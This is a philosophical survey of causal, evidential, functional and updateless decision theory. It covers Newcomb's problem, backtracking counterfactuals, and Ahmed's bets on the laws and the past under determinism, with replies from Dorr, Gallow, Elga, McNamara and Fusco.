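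Counterfactuals enter Lewis's formula through the dependency hypotheses. In an example he reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis can brush a cat called Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, softly or not at all. A dependency hypothesis specifies how Bruce would respond to each act, so there are 27 hypotheses. Suppose that stroking has no influence on purring, but that Lewis would stroke Bruce only if he were in a mood that makes Bruce purr softly "by emotional telepathy". In one sense, Bruce would then purr softly if Lewis stroked him, but Lewis excludes that sense as backtracking.

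Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the agent's disposition in place of the mood. If backtracking counterfactuals counted, one dependency hypothesis would be that she would get a million dollars if she took one box and a thousand if she took both. She would give this hypothesis nearly all her credence, so taking one box would have the higher expected utility under Lewis's formula.

In 1981 Lewis relied on his earlier papers, including the one from 1979, for a non-causal account of which counterfactuals count. He thought such an account was possible, but he did not think his decision theory depended on it. He needed only the claim that patterns of suitable counterfactuals express causal dependence, whether or not they also explain what causal dependence is. Elga's fried-egg example therefore does not refute CDT. If the 1979 ranking of worlds fails, a causal decision theorist can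 still tell the agent to hold fixed whatever she does not influence. As Gallow points out, Brian Skyrms built this instruction into his version of CDT, whereas Lewis used ordinary English counterfactuals on their standard reading.

The theory would lose its explanation of why she cannot influence yesterday's prediction. On the 1979 account, she cannot influence it because the closest worlds where she chooses differently match ours until shortly before her choice, long after the predictor has left. This explanation is weaker if the predictor scans her brain a moment before she decides, because the scan might then fall within the transition period, when the closest worlds have already begun to differ from ours. Lewis thought the timing of the prediction was irrelevant so long as her choice had no effect on it. That is a claim about causation, and it is not obvious that his ranking of worlds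 would support it in such a case.

### Which reading should guide a choice?

Terry Horgan pointed out that a backtracking reading favours taking one box. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that if the predictor is very reliable, there is a reading on which the agent would get a million by taking one box. He thinks the standard reading is still available, and is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. Since English allows both readings, the meaning of "would" cannot settle what the agent should do, and the two sides have to argue about which reading should guide a choice.

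Causal decision theorists can appeal to Kment's man at the tenth-floor window. He would jump only if a net were in place, but this gives him no reason to jump, because if he jumped for that reason, he would hit the ground. A one-boxer can answer that the link between jumping and the net breaks as soon as the man tries to exploit it, whereas the predictor has been right about 99% of the people who take one box in order to get the million. That difference is real, and it makes backtracking a much better guide to what the chooser will find in the box. A causal decision theorist will say that it is still only a guide to what she will find, since the link between smoking and cancer could be just as robust and would still give the smoker no reason to abstain.

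### Twins and calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish a predictor from a lesion, because the predictor has a model of how the agent makes decisions and the lesion does not represent her reasoning. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), she should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a CDT agent, when she imagines acting differently, changes only her act and its effects. She holds everything else fixed, including an accurate prediction of that act. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are adding 6,288 and 1,048, it makes little sense to imagine one displaying a different answer while the other still displays 7,336. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, concludes from a different problem that CDT's dependency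 hypotheses are "systematically impoverished".

This objection is strongest when the predictor is perfect. With a 99% predictor, one in a hundred people who take only the opaque box finds it empty, so the combination a CDT agent imagines does sometimes occur. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that errors weaken the connection without removing it, just as one calculator's output is still good evidence of another's even though either might malfunction.

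A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins illustrates the idea. The twins sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because it earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets only $1,000. An FDT agent asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. If it favours cooperating, both twins will cooperate, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

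The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the predictor's million. Lewis had himself argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He observed that the best way to predict someone's choice would be to build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation, and watch what it did. He concluded that rational prisoners defect.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, meaning both would behave differently if its output were different. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different. Correlation alone is not enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would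 not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

On this view, the prediction and the agent's choice both depend on the same mathematical function, which is not located in time. The choice does not cause yesterday's prediction, just as one calculator does not cause the other's answer. FDT still gives up the fixed past in one respect, because it tells the agent to suppose that the prediction would have been different. Lewis explained causation by counterfactual dependence between events, so for him a non-backtracking dependence of the prediction on her choice would be backward causation. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by having her suppose instead that a function had a different output, which is not an event.

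### A million in plain sight

In the standard problem, the agent cannot see inside one of the boxes. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. When a CDT agent sees both boxes full, she takes both. So does an EDT agent, because she already knows the million is there, and taking the extra $1,000 is better news than leaving it.

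Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, gives a different answer. Under most theories, an agent discards the possibilities that her observations have ruled out and then chooses the best act. A UDT agent instead chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make, and evaluates it as she would have before observing anything. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever policy she has. If her policy is to leave the $1,000 when the other box is full and take it when the other box is empty, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If her policy is to take both boxes regardless, she can expect $11,000. She therefore adopts the first policy and leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million in the other box.

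UDT thus goes further than the argument about calculators, which allows that seeing the box might settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with UDT's verdict and prefer a version of FDT that also compares policies. They support the verdict with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is safe, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent has any reason to pay. An agent who knows this about herself cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her to die. Many people think it is rational to pay, yet the choice has the same structure as the one between two full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people's intuitions about the two cases differ because of how vividly each story presents the money and the danger. They also acknowledge that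 by not paying, the hitchhiker would betray someone who saved her life. That matters more than they allow, because someone can think the hitchhiker ought to pay without thinking that paying serves her interests.

Schwarz finds such recommendations "insane". His example is a person who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who has no chance of being in a similar position again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. But this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

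### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Lewis imagined the one-boxers asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It was already absent when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

Lewis then argued that a one-boxer does not have to accept this answer. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns taking one box, then taking one box becomes excellent news, so EDT recommends it. The same reasoning applies if EDT condemns taking both. If EDT condemns neither, no one gets the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and EDT condemns taking one. Every case leads to a contradiction, so a follower of EDT can consistently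 deny that anyone could knowingly face a problem that richly rewards irrationality as she understands it. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the taunt, though they agree that a problem can be unfair. A predictor could enrich everyone who decides by picking the first option in the alphabet, and that would not make deciding this way rational. But that predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take, and anyone can take one box. They also note that a CDT agent would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, but if she heard about Newcomb's problem in advance, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, because doing so before the prediction would cause the million to be there.

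Schwarz replies that whether FDT agents do better depends on what is being compared. Given the same two boxes with the same contents, the person who takes both always leaves with $1,000 more. FDT agents end up with more money only because they more often find a full box. He agrees that this would matter to an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but the engineer might not choose FDT, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. The engineer could also build a CDT agent who cares about others. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, both prisoners get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. An agent who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent, whatever the clone does.

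He adds a case in which FDT agents do badly even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would. The case is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares because their argument rests mainly on how well FDT agents do. They could reply that FDT agents are more likely to have been born, but doing well would then depend on a choice that someone else made before the agent existed.

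### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a technical problem that CDT lacks. If a function gives a certain output for an input, it does so necessarily. An agent whose decision function outputs "one box" must therefore suppose something impossible when she considers what would happen if it output "both". Lewis's theory doesn't help, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent trivially true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unsettled conjectures, some of which must be impossible.

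Schwarz is less encouraged by the comparison with mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box, so by that standard, if it recommended taking both, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An FDT agent has to block most of these inferences while keeping the one about the prediction, and nobody has given a general rule for doing so. The comparison helps while she does not yet know what her function will output, but it helps less once she has worked that out and wants to know why the alternative would have been worse.

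A related problem is that a human predictor's model of someone is only roughly like her, whereas the twins are stipulated to compute exactly the same function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for one to vary with the other. Without one, the theory gives no definite answer about most real predictors.

Schwarz wonders why the agent should suppose anything impossible, since she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, which is a contingent matter. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, that she should imagine using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor examined her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently from the way it does. But she could suppose that she had already been a different kind of agent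 when the predictor examined her. On Lewis's standard reading, the predictor would then probably have put the million in the box, because her character came before the prediction and helped to cause it. A causal decision theorist can accept this counterfactual without backtracking, but will deny that it bears on the choice, because when the agent faces the boxes, what kind of agent she was yesterday is no longer up to her.

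## Two bets under determinism: holding both the past and the laws fixed

In causal decision theory, an agent should hold fixed whatever her choice does not influence. If determinism is true, she cannot fully do this. She influences neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, but together they entail which option she takes. To suppose that she takes another option, she has to suppose either a different past or a broken law.

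In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) sets out the conflict as an argument. Suppose you did not blink just now. It seems that if you had blinked, the distant past and the laws would have been the same. Anything that follows from the past and the laws together would then also have been true. But under determinism everything that actually happens follows from them, including your not blinking. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. Someone could accept this and conclude that counterfactuals are useless in a deterministic world. Dorr replies that people reason perfectly well about what would happen if certain dominoes fell, whether or not the world they imagine is deterministic. To avoid the conclusion, one can deny that the laws would have been the same, deny that the past would have been the same, or deny that whatever follows from several things that would have been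 true would also have been true.

Lewis does not hold the laws fixed, since his closest worlds contain a small miracle shortly before the act. This seems to imply that ordinary people can break laws of nature. Lewis answered this objection in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), a reply to Peter van Inwagen's argument that nobody could act otherwise if determinism were true. Suppose the past and the laws determined that Lewis would rest his hand on his desk. He claims that he was able to raise it, and that if he had, a miracle just beforehand would have broken a law. Raising his hand would neither have been that miracle nor have caused it. He claims only this weaker ability, not the incredible ability to do something that would itself break a law or cause a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light.

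This is a good defence of the claim that people could have acted otherwise. It helps CDT less, because an act's expected utility in Gibbard and Harper's formula depends on what would be true if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. That includes any miracle that would have occurred, so she can bet on the miracle.

### A bet on the laws

Arif Ahmed described such a bet in 2013. In McNamara's version, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, L is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. An agent is nearly certain of L and knows that she cannot affect whether it is true. She must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. It seems obvious that she should bet on L.

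Suppose L is true and she bets on it, so she wins. If she had bet against L instead, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. Betting against L would therefore win whenever betting on it would, so CDT cannot rank the bet against L lower.

CDT ranks betting against L higher if she gives any credence to L's being false whatever she does. Suppose her credence in L is 0.99, she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet, and she assumes that if L is false, it would be false whichever bet she took. Betting on L would win only if L is true and she actually bets on it, so its probability of winning is 0.495. Betting against L would win both in that case and if L is false, so its probability of winning is 0.505. If she becomes more confident that she will bet on L, both probabilities rise by the same amount, so the one-cent difference in expected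 value remains. Under CDT, she should therefore bet against a law that she is 99% sure of.

Lewis's distinction does not help her. He can insist that she would not cause the miracle, but the bet pays out all the same.

### A bet on the past

Ahmed's second case concerns a proposition H about the exact state of the world at some time long ago. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he chooses Christmas Day, 10 million BC. In McNamara's version, the agent knows that H and L together determine that she takes one bet, while L and the falsity of H determine that she takes the other:

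| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | −$10 |
| Generous bet | $10 | −$1 |

Her choice does not influence H, so CDT uses the same credence p in H for both bets. The modest bet is worth p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10, or 11p − 10 dollars. The generous bet is worth p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1, or 11p − 1 dollars, which is $9 more whatever p is. But if she takes the generous bet, H is almost certainly false and she loses $1. If she takes the modest bet, H is almost certainly true and she wins $1.

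Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could take a dollar from people every time they accept the generous bet. He also argues that it is in effect a bet against the laws. Someone who takes it wins only if H is true. But H and L together would have made her take the modest bet, so she wins only if L is false.

A causal decision theorist might reply that two of the four outcomes in the table cannot happen if L is true, and that once the agent deletes them, CDT recommends the modest bet. Ahmed answers that CDT does not permit this, because its formula gives weight to what would happen if she chose otherwise, even when she is sure that it won't happen.

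Others, including James Joyce, deny that this is a genuine decision, or at least a genuine Newcomb problem, because no set of dependency hypotheses represents it properly. A related suggestion is that determinism would leave the agent no free choice. Ahmed replies that any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT does not apply to people like us, and that a theory of choice should cover the decisions people actually face. He also thinks the problem remains if the laws are chancy, and describes laws under which CDT prefers a bet with an expected loss of 20 cents to one with an expected gain of 20 cents.

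The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many philosophers still take both boxes. Ahmed thinks his version is a stronger objection to CDT. Everyone he tried it on, in seminars and pubs, preferred the modest bet, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory must recommend it. The case also requires only a belief in determinism, which plenty of sensible people hold, rather than a fantastic predictor.

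### Elga's two questions

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, is less sure that a causal decision theorist can treat the two problems differently. The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem equally supports taking the generous bet, since the agent has no influence over H and the generous bet is better whether or not H is true. Someone who accepts the argument in one case therefore has reason to accept it in the other.

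Elga develops this problem into a dilemma between two claims. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say "yes" when asked whether it is true. The second is that if one option is better than another no matter what the facts outside your influence are, as in Newcomb's problem, you must take it. A causal decision theorist wants to accept both. Elga proves that the two claims can't both hold under any theory in which an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. Such theories include EDT, Gibbard and Harper's theory, Lewis's, and many others.

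In both of Elga's problems, the agent either raises her hand or keeps it down. In the first, raising it affirms the theory L and keeping it down denies L. In the second, she badly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H is now the proposition that the world was in a state at the start of 1900 that, given L, guarantees that she raises her hand. She has no influence over H, so keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes.

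If she raises her hand, L can be true only if H is true. If she keeps it down, H can be true only if L is false. Write P-up and P-down for the probabilities on the suppositions that she raises her hand and that she keeps it down. A theory that tells her to affirm L must make P-up(L) greater than P-down(not L), because those are her chances of speaking the truth. It follows that:

P-up(H) ≥ P-up(L) > P-down(not L) ≥ P-down(H)

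H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand. If she wants H badly enough, the theory implies that she should raise it, which corresponds to taking one box.

A follower of EDT accepts this result and answers "no" to the second question. Elga does not choose an answer and admits he wishes he did not have to. He describes two proposals that change how CDT calculates expected utility. Sandgren and Williamson exclude combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses that the laws rule out. Kment evaluates each option on the assumption that no fact outside the agent's influence prevents her from taking it. Brian Hedden instead replaces CDT with a theory based on what would happen if the agent acted, whether or not her act would cause it.

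### Letting the microscopic past differ

Dorr keeps CDT's formula but changes the account of counterfactuals. He thinks that if you had blinked, the laws would still have held without exception, and history would have been very slightly different all the way back. Loewer's view is similar.

Lewis doubted that two lawful histories could stay nearly alike for long, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers that if the past is finite, a lawful history can stay as close to ours as one likes, provided it starts from a similar enough state. He then uses the growth of small differences to support his own view. Lawful histories that closely match ours until a given moment will differ greatly from one another a second later, so almost any pattern of firing neurons should occur in some of them, including the one that makes you blink. This argument depends partly on an unproved conjecture,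 but physicists make similar assumptions when they derive equations that work extremely well. Dorr admits exceptions. For example, a big comet could not have hit Washington yesterday unless it had already been on a different path for some time.

Dorr also does not accept that his view makes people cause differences in the distant past. On Lewis's view, which allows a transition period, the last few seconds already depend on what people do now. Dorr sees no reason why dependence over billions of years should count as backward causation if dependence over a few seconds does not, especially if the longer dependence involves only microscopic facts.

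His main argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law that is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Frank would have spent his whole career defending something false. If Frank believed this, he could also console himself over any regret by thinking that his career would have been worthless if he had acted more wisely.

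Dorr's counterfactuals give the answers most people want in both of Ahmed's cases. L would have been true whichever bet the agent took, so she should bet on it. In Betting on the Past, H would have been true if she had taken the modest bet and false if she had taken the generous one, so she is choosing between winning $1 and losing $1. The contents of an ordinary Newcomb box are a large-scale fact about the past, so Dorr can hold them fixed and recommend taking both boxes.

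Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes a different bet on the past that raises a problem for Dorr's account. The agent is certain that the universe began in exact state c. The first bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and the second pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. She should surely take the first and win $10. But if she does, then on Dorr's account the universe would have begun differently had she taken the second, and she would have won $11. If she takes the second, she wins $1, and would have won nothing from the first. The second bet comes out $1 better in both cases, so under CDT she should take it, even though this means betting against something she is certain of.

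Dorr can reply that no human could be in this position. A description of the early universe detailed enough to settle what someone does today would have to give the positions of an enormous number of particles with extreme precision. If the agent thinks of c merely as "however the universe actually began", the $10 bet cannot lose, as Gallow acknowledges. So Dorr's version of CDT goes wrong only for agents with superhuman knowledge, while Lewis's goes wrong for anyone confident of a deterministic law. That is a considerable practical advantage, but Dorr's version is less satisfying as an explanation of rational choice, because its advice to Gallow's agent is just as bad as Lewis's advice to bet against L.

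### Keeping both

Gallow wants to hold both the past and the laws fixed. He accepts that if the agent had chosen differently, no miracle would have occurred, and that if she had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state. But he denies that we may combine these into a single claim about what would have happened.

Gallow's counterfactuals come from causal models, which list some variables and specify how they influence one another. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, he changes it and holds fixed everything that variable does not influence. One model contains the agent's bet, whether a miracle occurs, and how much she wins. Changing the bet does not affect whether a miracle occurs, so she would not have profited by betting on one. Replacing the miracle with the initial state gives the same kind of result. But no correct model contains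 her choice, the miracle and the initial state together, because Gallow requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible.

Because of this, Elga's proof does not apply to Gallow's view. Suppose the agent gives L a credence of 0.99 and H a credence of 0.5. If L and H kept these values on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, ordinary probability theory would require a probability of at least 0.49 that both are true, but they cannot both be true on that supposition. Gallow can therefore keep both values only by refusing to combine them.

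One of Schwarz's eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023) concerns Gallow's claim that the agent's choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs. On Lewis's standards, the closest worlds where she chooses differently all contain a miracle. Gallow replies that she could also have made her actual choice in slightly different ways, some of them miraculous, so the choice itself does not determine whether a miracle occurs. He considers these variations because, without them, the birth of Jesus would count as enough to determine the Defenestration of Prague, simply because both events happened. Schwarz still finds it odd to say that worlds with miracles are as close to ours as our own world is, and sees little independent support for it.

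Under Gallow's theory, someone should accept a deal that pays if there is no miracle, and another that pays if the universe began in state c. But the theory has no model for a third deal that depends on both conditions, so it doesn't determine whether to accept it. In his last objection, Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept the first two deals but unclear what to do about the third.

In the comments, Gallow answers that good bets do not always combine into a good bet. If you take a bet by tossing a coin, it could be reasonable to bet that the coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither. The comparison is not very close, because each coin bet has only an even chance of winning. Schwarz's bettor is confident that there is no miracle and confident of c, so she may also be confident of both together. Gallow says he is undecided about combining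 such claims in general. In Ahmed's own Betting on the Past, the generous bet is $9 ahead when H is held fixed.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

McNamara thinks Lewis's critics and defenders have both looked for a single rule, when what to hold fixed depends on the context. When Frank is debating whether L is true, listeners hold L fixed, which is why the glass of water seems harmless. A decision also raises a question, usually the one that distinguishes the columns of the decision table, and the agent should hold its answer fixed. Her choice must not influence the answer, and every possible answer must be compatible with every option. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so betting on L is worth nearly $1 to her and betting against it is worth nearly nothing.

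Betting on the Past raises two questions. One is whether H is true. The other comes from a second table that describes the same payoffs:

| | L true | L false, H true | L false, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| Generous bet | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

The agent cannot hold the answers to both questions fixed, because H and L together rule out the generous bet. McNamara concludes that it is indeterminate what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and that she should hold neither answer fixed. On his theory, her credence that she would win if she took a bet equals her credence that she wins given that she takes it. CDT therefore recommends the same bet as EDT. The modest bet is worth about $1 and the generous bet about −$1.

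McNamara finds only one suitable question in Newcomb's problem, which is how much money is in the opaque box. He therefore keeps the usual advice to take both boxes and rejects Elga's comparison. Taking both boxes is better on every admissible way of settling what would have happened, whereas the generous bet is better on only some.

Zach Barnett asked McNamara why Newcomb's problem does not also raise the question of whether the predictor was right. McNamara answers that the agent's choice can affect this, since the agent is able to make the prediction wrong even if she is sure that she won't. That is a real difference between a prediction and a law, but it is less clear why two competing questions should lead the agent to hold nothing fixed. She could hold L fixed, as she does in Betting on the Laws, and the modest bet would still be the better choice. McNamara gets the attractive answer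 by turning CDT into its rival in just the kind of case where Ahmed said the rival was better.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco questions the assumption in Elga's proof that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. She starts from a case of Gibbard and Harper's in which Death has an appointment with you in either Damascus or Aleppo. He wrote the city in his book weeks ago, and the book is almost always right. As you lean towards Aleppo, you become more confident that he wrote Aleppo, although you can't influence what he wrote. So your credences about the past change as you make up your mind.

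Fusco treats deterministic laws as another such predictor. Elga's two problems offer different prizes, so they may lead the agent to lean towards different acts and to change her credences in different ways. The probabilities she uses when deciding whether to affirm L may then differ from those she uses when H is at stake, so Elga's inequalities need not contradict each other. This could answer the proof against CDT, but it would not make the generous bet less costly. As long as the agent holds H fixed, that bet is $9 better at every credence, so she leans towards it, and the more she does, the surer she becomes that she will lose a dollar.
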